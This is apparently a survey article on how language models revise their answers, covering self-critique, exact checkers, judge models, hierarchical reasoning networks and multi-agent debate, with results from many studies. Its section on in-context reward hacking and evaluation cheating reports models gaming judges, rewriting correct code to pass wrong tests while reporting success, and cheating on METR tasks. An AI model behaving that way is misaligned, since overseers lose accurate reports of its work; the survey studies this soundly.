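An unusually high rate of revision can be a warning sign. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a clue to lead another to certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined this kind of wavering, among other failures, in ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models.

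### Revising many samples before a vote

Models are still poor at picking out their best answer. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested this on 86 competition problems, with eight sampled solutions for each, and reports that GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one for only 41.9%. A scaffold can combine self-critique with majority vote so that the model does not have to choose.

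*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a model writes eight independent solutions to a problem and revises each one for four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises the result and then corrects it. The final answer is the majority vote over the eight revised solutions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, this method beat a majority vote over eight unrevised solutions for all four models tested.

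| Model | One solution | Vote over eight | Revision without a critique, then vote | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2% | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

The third column shows an ablation in which the corrector saw the solution but no critique of it. For the smaller model, 26.2 of the 28.6 points gained over plain voting remained without the critique. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the model work through the solution again. Some of it may come from finishing incomplete solutions or putting answers into the form that the scoring program requires.

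The comparison holds the number of solutions fixed but not the number of model calls. Eight plain solutions take eight calls, whereas the full method takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3, or 104. More rounds did not always help. With eight solutions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 32.5% on a small set of contest problems after four rounds and 27.5% after five.

Huang and colleagues found that an earlier method, debate between copies of a model, did worse than majority voting when both used the same number of responses. They had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate GSM8K problems for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-critique with voting, so their gains show that a second pass can help, but not that it is the best use of the extra calls.

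### Training a model to revise

Developers can also train a model to revise its answers. SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2024) does this with reinforcement learning over more than one attempt. If only a correct final answer is rewarded, the model can get the reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it. SCoRe therefore adds a reward for improvement between attempts. Another method, ReVISE, trains the model to decide whether to stop or refine its answer, according to a review by Bilal and colleagues.

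In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with examples of a model checking and correcting itself, then apply reinforcement learning. They measure the result by comparing the first and last attempts within a single output, calculating the share of wrong first attempts that end right and the share of right ones that end wrong. These shares are c and γ for the whole output, so the same accounting applies. However, an answer that goes from right to wrong and back counts as unchanged.

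A less resource-intensive approach is to train a model to fix artificial errors inserted into worked solutions. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that this does not produce self-correction. The researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and let the model continue. They then checked whether the model used its next step to recognise the error and the following step to correct it. Checking these separately is useful because a model can recognise an error without correcting it. Li likewise found that a model's error detection rate did not predict its correction rate.

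### Reflection inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" in their working, so they may be criticising their own answers within a single reply. To test whether this affects accuracy, a researcher can mark each candidate answer in the working, score the first and the last, and count the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong between them.

*First Try Matters* (2025) analysed reasoning models on mathematics problems in this way and found that reflection after the first candidate answer rarely changed it. Training on examples with more reflection improved accuracy, but mainly by making the first candidate correct more often. Reflective text can therefore be useful as training material even if it seldom corrects an answer when the model is in use.

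This is compatible with reasoning models having a smaller blind spot, because the tests for that blind spot insert an error and let the model continue from it. A model may correct a slip halfway through a calculation, before it reaches its first candidate answer. An analysis that starts at the first candidate would not count that correction. To measure these earlier corrections, researchers also have to score the intermediate steps, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for an argument in ordinary language.

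## What changes when the feedback comes from a test or a judge?

In self-critique, the model has to find its own errors. A test or a judge can find them instead, but some are more reliable than others. A program that counts words always gets the count right, whereas a language model that grades essays makes mistakes, and revisions can come to exploit them. Even with perfect feedback, the model still has to make the right change, and researchers can study that step separately by using checkers that make no errors.

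### Exact checkers

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a simple program can check. There were three families of tasks, with 480 cases in each:

- **Exact length:** the text must have a set number of words, between 10 and 500, and include three to five given words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** certain words must appear, stand at given positions or end given sentences.
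- **Compositional:** the text must have a set number of sentences, and must also avoid certain words or keep every sentence within a given length range.

After each draft, the program lists every requirement that the draft breaks. For exact length, it gives the current word count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The loop stops at the first draft that meets all the requirements, or after eight revisions. The same rules generate the feedback and determine success, so no run can fail because its feedback was wrong or incomplete.

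The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the models.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Mean of the three final rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
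| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two strongest models almost always succeeded, so the paper's title describes the other models better. Size alone does not explain the ranking, since Llama 3.1 8B had a higher mean than Llama 3.1 70B. The ranking also depends on the task. Llama 3.1 70B scored 45 points higher than Qwen3.7 Plus on exact length but 22.5 points lower on the lexical tasks.

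Very few first drafts had exactly the right length, so nearly all the success on those tasks came from later rounds. Some of it could be luck, because eight revisions give a model eight more chances. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had written nine unrelated drafts, each with a 5.2% chance of success, it would have succeeded on only 1 − 0.948^9, or about 38%, of the cases, so the reports must have guided its revisions. This argument does not work for the compositional tasks, because repeated drafting could explain a rise like Qwen3 32B's, from 75.0% to 97.9%.

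In the two-rate accounting, the corruption rate here is zero because the loop stops as soon as a draft passes. The correction rate changes from round to round. On exact length, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 29% of its remaining failures in the first revision, 45% in the second, 58% in the third and 75% in the fourth, probably because each revision brought the text closer to the target. Qwen3 14B fixed 3%, 4%, 4% and 1.5% in the same four revisions. A forecast based on the first revision alone would be too low for GPT-5.6 Sol and too high for Qwen3 14B.

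Some models might have started from drafts that were easier to fix. To test this, the researchers gave pairs of models the same starting drafts on 240 exact-length cases. Starting from drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 85.4% of cases and GLM-4 9B itself on 8.3%. Llama 3.1 8B led by at least 42 percentage points in all six such comparisons. It also did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

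### Requested and actual changes

Exact length also makes it possible to measure how a model responds to a correction. If a draft has W(t) words and the target is N, then

requested change = N − W(t)

actual change = W(t+1) − W(t)

Suppose a draft has 112 words and the target is 100, so the requested change is −12. A model that removes either five or 30 words has changed the length in the right direction. But removing five leaves the draft seven words too long, and removing 30 leaves it 18 words too short, which is a larger error than the original 12.

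Jiang and colleagues kept the texts fixed and varied only the target, asking ten open models to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. They recorded each model's median actual change for each request, which gives its response curve. A perfect reviser would always add or remove exactly the number of words requested. The curves measured on 24 texts closely matched the ranking of responses on 48 new ones, so they describe stable behavior.

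The next table compares two models on the 48 new texts, before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. The first two columns overlap because an edit can go in the right direction but overshoot badly.

| Model | Right direction | Error became larger | Word count unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
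| Qwen3 8B, before | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

Llama learned to act on the request through training. Qwen made fewer harmful edits after training, but it left the word count unchanged even more often. Performance did not improve steadily with model size. For every request between removing 10 words and adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in word count was zero.

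The curves are less useful for forecasting a whole run. They predicted edits in real multi-round runs with an average error of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a single curve shared by all models. But for six of the nine models in that test, assuming no change in word count gave a smaller error than the model's own curve. None of the ten models was a leading commercial one, so the curves do not show what GPT-5.6 Sol does differently.

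### Drafts that come back word for word

Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft character for character. This happened in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. Many ended with the same draft three times in a row, even though the model received a report of what was wrong with each draft. The locally run models always picked the most probable token, which makes repetition more likely.

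More rounds of revision rarely helped. The researchers selected 144 failed runs and continued them for up to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them runs of Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 ran out of context.

Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target. Repetition might cause the failure, or it might just be a sign of a hard case. To investigate, the researchers took runs that had started repeating and deleted the earlier drafts and reports, keeping only the task, the current draft and its report. In 83 such runs, this made Llama 3.1 8B produce a new draft at the next step 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose only from 10.8% to 21.7%. GLM-4 9B's final success rate rose from 3.3% to 8.3%.

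On lexical and compositional tasks with three other models, deleting the history changed how often the next draft was new by −61 to +36 points. Clearing the context therefore does not always fix a stuck loop, so developers need to test it on their own model and task.

### Refining or sampling again

A checker does two jobs in a loop. It tells the model what is wrong, and it stops the loop when an answer is right. As with oracle feedback, the second job alone can produce large gains. If each independent attempt has a chance q of being right, then k attempts with an exact checker succeed with probability

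1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 10%, fifteen attempts give a 79% chance of success, though no attempt is any better than the first.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) separated the two jobs using GPT-4. The tasks were combining four numbers to make 24 (the Game of 24), colouring the points of a graph so that linked points had different colours, and planning how to stack blocks. GPT-4 first criticised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced its criticism with an exact checker, reduced the checker's report to "wrong", and finally removed the report and the history, so that GPT-4 received only the original prompt each time until an answer passed the checker.

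Self-critique made results worse on almost all the tasks, partly because GPT-4 rejected many of its own valid solutions. The exact checker produced large gains, but more detail in its report often made no difference, and repeating the original prompt kept most of the gains. For GPT-4 on these puzzles, the checker helped mainly by recognising right answers. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol on exact length show that this is not true of every model and task.

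*Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) compared refinement with sampling when the feedback is a score. In its method, Iterative Agent Decoding, the scaffold keeps the best and worst answers so far and prompts the model to improve on the best while avoiding the mistakes of the worst. The alternative, best-of-N, takes N independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score. One task was to turn a rough sketch of a web page into code, scored on how well the layout matched the intended page. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 17.9 with a single answer.

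| Answers generated | Self-Refine | Best-of-N | Iterative Agent Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.5 | 21.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 19.9 | 25.8 | 26.8 |

Self-Refine, which relies on the model's own criticism, stopped improving almost at once. Iterative Agent Decoding beat best-of-N, but its lead shrank from 3.3 points with two answers to 1.0 with six. The two methods that used the layout score to select answers were also measured by it, which could have inflated their results. However, the lead at six answers was 2.0 points for text placement and about 1.5 for image placement, and the scaffold used neither measure for selection.

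The researchers also reduced the temperature to 0.1, so that repeated answers were nearly the same. Best-of-N stopped improving after two answers, while Iterative Agent Decoding kept improving. This shows that the feedback contributes something beyond random variety. The comparison is unfair to best-of-N, though, because it depends on variety and nobody would normally run it at that temperature.

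### Hints from a model that knows the answer

On many tasks with a known answer, the solver needs more explanation than a simple checker can give. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, read the correct answer, along with a worked solution where one existed, and wrote a hint without revealing the answer. The solver had up to ten attempts and could see all its earlier attempts and hints. The scaffold retried only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

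Better feedback helped Llama 4 Maverick on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest mathematics problems. It scored 73.3% with the hints, 26.7 points (eight problems) higher than when the scaffold reported only that the answer was wrong. The Llama models ran at temperature 0, so a bare "wrong" was unlikely to change their answers much, and sampling at a higher temperature might have closed some of the gap.

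Even with the hints, every solver levelled off below its target accuracy, the score it would reach if it used all the feedback correctly. Most gains came in the first two to four rounds. On AIME, even the best models finished 15–25% below the target. The researchers call this resistance to feedback "feedback friction". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the strongest solver tested, most of the remaining errors came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback, not from bad hints.

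On multiple-choice questions with four options, a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would need at most four attempts, but the models often stayed with one or two options throughout. Raising the temperature and listing the rejected answers both helped, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The researchers ruled out overconfidence and familiarity with the subject as causes. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't explain the failures either. These solvers date from early 2025, and newer models may use hints better.

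In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop for three textbook problems in quantum field theory and string theory. An Actor proposes a solution, a Critic that has seen the reference solution comments on it, and a separate Judge scores each version out of 100. With DeepSeek-R1 70B as both Actor and Critic, the average score rose from 67.3 to 80.7 over at most four attempts, and 65.7% of 900 runs reached an acceptable solution.

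The researchers also calculated the average change in score at the next attempt for solutions that currently score s:

v(s) = average of (next score − s)

Where v(s) is zero, another round does not improve the score on average. On the string theory problem, this happened at a score near 63 for both the 70B Actor and an 8B one, so the larger model did not remove the bottleneck. The same curve would appear if the solutions never changed and the Judge's scores merely fluctuated around 63, but in either case the criticism was no longer improving the work.

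The Critic's tone had a limited effect. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the Critic, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on average with gentle or constructive comments than with harsh ones, but how often it solved the problem did not change significantly. Tone had no reliable effect on either DeepSeek model. Telling the 70B Actor that it was an expert or a student made no measurable difference.

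### Feedback on a research report

Each task in both experiments had a single correct answer, but a long report can gain and lose many good points in the same revision. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, tested agents that search the web and write cited reports. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each of the 50 tasks, and GPT-5.2 judged which criteria each report met.

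In one condition, the agent revised its report without being told what was wrong with it. In the other, a model looked for patterns in the criteria the report had met and missed, then advised the agent on how to improve its research, for example by consulting primary legal texts instead of policy summaries. This advice is based on the same criteria that determine the score, so it is better informed than most users' comments would be.

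For each revision, the table gives the share of previously missed criteria that it met and the share of previously met criteria that it missed. These are the correction rate c and the corruption rate γ, calculated for criteria instead of answers. The break-even level is c/(c + γ). All figures are percentages.

| Agent and revision | Met before | Gained | Lost | Break-even level | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
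| GPT-4.1, self-reflection | 51.6 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4.1, first advice | 51.6 | 36.9 | 16.9 | 68.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1, second advice | 62.2 | 27.2 | 23.6 | 53.5 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, self-reflection | 63.9 | 26.2 | 16.0 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first advice | 63.9 | 39.6 | 13.4 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, second advice | 71.1 | 31.5 | 9.0 | 77.9 | 74.6 |

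Both agents were already close to the break-even level for self-reflection, so their extra searching changed almost nothing overall. The first piece of advice more than doubled the share of previously missed criteria that GPT-4.1 went on to meet. After the second, GPT-4.1 was above its break-even level and its report got worse, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was still below its break-even level and continued to improve.

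The scaffold makes the agent rewrite the whole report each time. In its third report, GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of the web addresses cited in its second, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Sabharwal and colleagues argue that this explains why GPT-4.1 lost more. The explanation is plausible, but the study included only three models, so the explanation needs a direct test, such as using a scaffold that edits the old report instead of replacing it.

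Advice also can't supply evidence the agent doesn't find. In a task on a company's finances, the agent followed the advice to use quarterly filings but said one key figure was unavailable. The calculations that needed this figure then failed, and the score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

Users can also provide information that no model could work out from its draft, such as what they wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions with and without user feedback on 1,000 naturally occurring examples. A large model resolved 70% of the issues without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. This measure covers only whether the issue was resolved, so it would miss any damage the revision did elsewhere.

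### Judges that make mistakes

No program can check exactly whether an essay is good, so scaffolds often use a language model as the judge. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that without an exact checker, it is easier to mistake a model for a competent critic, because nothing exposes its errors.

Even a fairly accurate judge can approve mostly wrong answers. Let q be the share of attempts that are right, a the chance that the judge approves a right answer, and f the chance that it approves a wrong one. If the scaffold keeps sampling until the judge approves an answer, the chance that this answer is right is

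q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·f)

Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the attempts are right, 95% of approved answers are right. If 10% of attempts are right, the figure falls to 68%, and if 1% are right, it falls to 16%. Making more attempts raises the chance that the judge will approve something, but not the chance that an approved answer is right. The judge's mistakes therefore do the most harm on hard tasks, where a developer most wants its help.

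Different judges can also give very different results for the same work. In the physics experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that Claude Haiku 4.5 had solved the string theory problem in about 1% of runs, while QwQ-32B put the figure at 31% for the same transcripts. Niarchos and colleagues checked unusual cases by hand and found QwQ-32B broadly reliable. Still, a reader who saw only one figure would not know how much it depended on the judge.

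Judges may also favour text they wrote themselves, which researchers call self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own text from text by others. After further training, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. In any loop where one model both writes and judges, a high score may therefore partly reflect familiar wording.

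A related problem arises when a loop's own judge helps define success. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a self-correction scaffold that estimates how serious the errors in an answer are and restores the previous version if the estimate rises. The paper reports 41% less "overshoot" than the best earlier method, but defines overshoot as a rise in that same estimate. Its accuracy figures are better evidence because they compare answers with known solutions. Accuracy was 79.8%, against 73.6% for the earlier method, on a benchmark the researchers built themselves.

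### In-context reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means that a model learns to get a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Something similar, called in-context reward hacking, can happen in a loop while the model's weights stay fixed. The model can adapt to a score through the feedback in its context, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

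Suppose a judge grades essays well overall but gives slightly too much credit for length and a confident tone. In the first round, its comments lead the writer to fix a real gap in the argument, and the essay also gets a little longer. After a few rounds the real faults are gone, but the writer can still raise the score by making the essay longer and more confident. The score then keeps rising while the quality stays the same or falls. This can happen without either model intending it, because the writer revises toward whatever the judge rewards.

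Two papers established the problem in 2024. In one of them, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues focused on harmful side effects. In one of their examples, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter sees its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as a significant gap between a model's scores and human scores for the same essays, which is easier to measure. One model edited the essays and another scored them and gave comments, while human readers scored them separately using the same criteria. The study found that revision alone can open such a gap. The editing model never received the human scores, so it could not adapt to them. The test in which Gemini 3.5 Flash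 judged repeatedly polished abstracts had no human scores for comparison.

*COBALT* (2026) found the problem in programming too. It gave models incorrect test cases as feedback while they revised their code. The models could not edit the tests, but they could change correct code to satisfy a wrong test. Even the latest models in the study did this in a considerable number of cases. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. A coding agent that does this will report success, and the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

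Exact checkers do not remove the problem, because they check only what they were written to check. On the exact-length tasks, Qwen3.7 Plus succeeded in 42.9% of cases. When the final text also had to keep all the names of people, places and similar items from the draft, the figure fell to 31.3%. In the 11.6% of cases that made up the difference, the model met the stated requirements but dropped at least one name. The research agents show a similar pattern. Advice on their research improved coverage and factual accuracy but did not address presentation, and presentation scores rose for one model and fell for the other two.

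### Cheating on the evaluation itself

The program that scores an evaluation is also a judge, and an agent can exploit its weaknesses. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

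The three estimates differ because METR used different rules for scoring runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The choice of rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20, and METR did not consider any of the estimates robust.

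## Does dividing the work into levels help, and can the levels be tested separately?

In most of the loops described so far, one model does the main work, sometimes with a test or a judge to check it. Larger systems divide the work among levels, such as a slow and a fast module in one network, or an orchestrator and its subagents. A hierarchy may outperform a flat design, and it may also be easier to evaluate if an engineer can test each level alone and use the results to predict how the whole system will behave.

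### Simon's condition

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that a hierarchy is easy to analyse when its parts interact weakly. He called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a longer one the parts affect each other only through their overall condition, not their internal details.

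One of his examples was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles halves every hour, while a difference between two rooms shrinks by 2% an hour. After six hours, an 8-degree difference between cubicles has fallen to about 0.1 degrees, but an 8-degree difference between rooms is still about 7 degrees. From then on, a forecaster can give each room a single temperature and ignore the cubicles, but only because the two rates are so different.

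An AI hierarchy can fail Simon's condition in several ways. A small detail within one level may matter to another, as when a subagent's report omits an exception and the orchestrator plans the rest of the project without it. The levels may change at similar speeds, so the faster one doesn't settle before the slower one changes. If developers trained the levels together, each has adapted to the other, so testing one with a substitute for the other reveals little about the original pair. Agents that exchange no messages can also fail on the same tasks because they run on the same model.

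### A slow and a fast module in one network

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented a small network, known as HRM, with two levels inside it. They trained it on hard Sudoku puzzles, mazes and ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. HRM has 27 million weights and writes no text while it works. A fast module, L, updates its state at every step, and a slow module, H, updates its state once every T steps:

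zL(i) = fL( zL(i−1), zH(i−1), x )

zH(i) = fH( zH(i−1), zL(i) ) if i is a multiple of T, and zH(i−1) otherwise

answer = fO( zH(N·T) )

Here x is the encoded puzzle, zL and zH are the two states (arrays of numbers), and fL and fH are small transformers. After N slow updates, fO turns the slow state into a filled-in grid. In the published experiments, N and T were both 2, so a full pass had four fast updates and two slow ones.

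An outer loop repeats this whole process for up to 16 passes, starting each new pass from both states left by the previous one. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and immediately adjusts the weights, a method called deep supervision. The network therefore learns to improve on whatever state it receives. It also learns a signal for stopping early, but the released code does not use this signal in testing and runs all 16 passes.

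Wang and colleagues reported 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and credited the hierarchy. In their account, the fast module settles on a result, the slow module uses it to update its own state, and that new state gives the fast module a new problem. If so, the design would have the separation of speeds that Simon described. But the fast module gets only two steps before each slow update. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, also points out that in the original paper's seven-step example, the fast state was still far from settled at the point where the training method assumes it has settled.

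### What the ablations credit

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden tasks in August 2025, and it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The two scored the same with a single outer pass. HRM led with more passes, but it also does more computation with the same number of weights, which may explain part of the lead.

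The outer loop had a much larger effect. Two passes instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the one-pass accuracy. Most of this benefit came from training with the loop rather than from running it at test time. A network trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time beat a network trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

Much of the score also came from practice on the test tasks. HRM trains on the example grids of the tasks it will be tested on, but not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed all other training tasks, accuracy fell only from 41% to 31%. The network identifies each task by a label it learned in training, so it can't attempt a task it has never seen.

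In October 2025, Ge, Liao and Poggio, in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and expanded the fast one from four layers to eight. The single-module version did about as well or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Their evidence is two training curves, and they don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so it rules out a large benefit from the slow module but not a small one.

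Jolicoeur-Martineau went further with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one two-layer network for both jobs. The network updates a working state z six times, using the puzzle and the current answer y, and then uses z to update y. The table gives accuracy on a set of hard Sudoku puzzles.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM, one shared network | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
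| TRM with fewer updates per pass | 73.7% |
| TRM trained with HRM's shortcut | 56.5% |

TRM did worse with separate networks, even though they doubled the number of weights. The largest drop came from using HRM's training shortcut, which calculates weight changes from only the last update of each module. TRM normally uses all seven updates in the final round of a pass, and with the shortcut it did hardly better than HRM. But TRM is not completely flat. It keeps an answer and a working state apart and updates them at different rates, so the experiment is evidence against separate modules but not against separate states.

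TRM's advantage was smaller on ARC-AGI. With 7 million weights, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won first prize for papers in the competition that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reviews. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) caution that the ARC-AGI-1 score also depends on the testing procedure, in which the model solves many altered copies of each puzzle and takes a majority vote.

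The case for repeated refinement is strong because several groups found large effects. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) adds another comparison on Sudoku. A transformer that refined a single state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, and networks that did not refine their answer solved far fewer than either.

It is harder to tell whether the hierarchy helps a little or not at all. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives ARC Prize's figures as 35.7% without the hierarchy and 39.0% with it. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised HRM's ARC-AGI-1 accuracy by a similar amount, from 36.50% to 39.75%, by changing only a rule for scaling signals and starting weights inside the model. Repeated training runs varied by only about 0.5 points, so a 3-point gap is probably not luck. But the gap in ARC Prize's figures could come from technical settings rather than the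 hierarchy, because ARC Prize did not tune the transformer it used for comparison.

All of these results come from small networks that solve grid puzzles. *Mimir* (2026) applies the two-module design to text, in a model with 1.38 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The puzzle ablations cannot establish which parts of that model matter.

### Interfering with one level at a time

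Even if the hierarchy adds little accuracy, it gives researchers two states they can test separately. Rodrigues and Kang froze each state in the released HRM networks. In Sudoku, freezing the slow state early in the run lowered the share of correctly filled cells by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference. They conclude that the slow state holds the developing solution.

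In mazes, the answer depended on how the researchers interfered with a state. They either set it to zero at every pass or replaced it at one pass with the state from a different maze. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of valid paths.

| Interference | Slow state | Fast state |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero at every pass | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Replaced at one pass, from the fifth on | Almost none until the last pass, then −26 | −43 to −56 |

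A researcher who only set states to zero would conclude that the slow module matters most, while one who only swapped states between mazes would conclude that the fast module does. Both results can be correct, because the fast module may be able to rebuild an empty state from the maze and the slow state, whereas a state from another maze gives it a wrong path to follow. Ablating one level therefore measures both what that level contributed and how well the other level compensates for that kind of damage.

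Being able to read information from a level's state is even weaker evidence of what that level does. Simple classifiers could detect broken Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy from either level's state. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions the classifiers relied on, the network's performance changed no more than when they removed random directions, so the network did not seem to depend on the information in that form.

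### Several agents instead of one

A multi-agent system is hard to compare fairly with a single agent, because it usually uses more tokens. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It also reported that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra tokens.

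In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues standardised the tools and token budgets. They compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents:

- independent agents whose results the scaffold combines
- an orchestrator with subagents
- equal agents that talk to each other
- an orchestrator whose subagents also talk to each other

With three families of models and four benchmarks, this made 180 configurations.

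The results varied greatly with the task. On financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and market data in parallel, the orchestrator arrangement scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On web research, agents working as equals scored 9.2% higher than a single agent, and the orchestrator arrangement scored 0.2% higher. On PlanCraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft, every multi-agent arrangement scored 39–70% lower. These percentages are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 30% to 54% accuracy is an 80% gain.

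Simon's condition helps explain the contrast. An analyst of revenue and an analyst of costs can each finish before needing the other's result, and a short summary is then enough. In PlanCraft, each crafting step uses up materials that later steps need, so an agent needs the exact current inventory. Dividing such a task among agents uses part of the budget on messages and still leaves each agent with incomplete information.

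Kim and colleagues also found that coordination tended to stop helping once a single agent solved about 45% of the tasks. The two-rate accounting predicts an effect in this direction. However, the 45% figure is a pattern across four benchmarks, and the statistical model behind it explained only about half of the variation in performance.

### Debate and majority vote

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Comparing debate with a majority vote over the same number of responses, produced without discussion, shows what the discussion adds. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did worse with debate than with voting when the number of responses was equal, and newer results are mostly similar.

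*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. Debate often failed to beat majority vote by a single model, even when it used more computation. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li found that voting alone produced most of the gains credited to debate. They also prove that, in a mathematical model of debate, an agent's confidence in the right answer can rise or fall in any one debate, but its average over many debates stays the same from round to round. Discussion then makes agents agree more without making them right more often. The proof depends on how the model assumes agents update their beliefs, and would not cover an agent that spots a checkable error in another's answer.

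Whether voting helps depends on how often the agents fail on the same tasks. Suppose three agents each solve 70% of tasks, and the vote is right whenever at least two of them are.

| How the failures overlap | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| No task defeats more than one agent | 100% |
| Failures are independent | 78.4% |
| All three agents fail on the same tasks | 70% |
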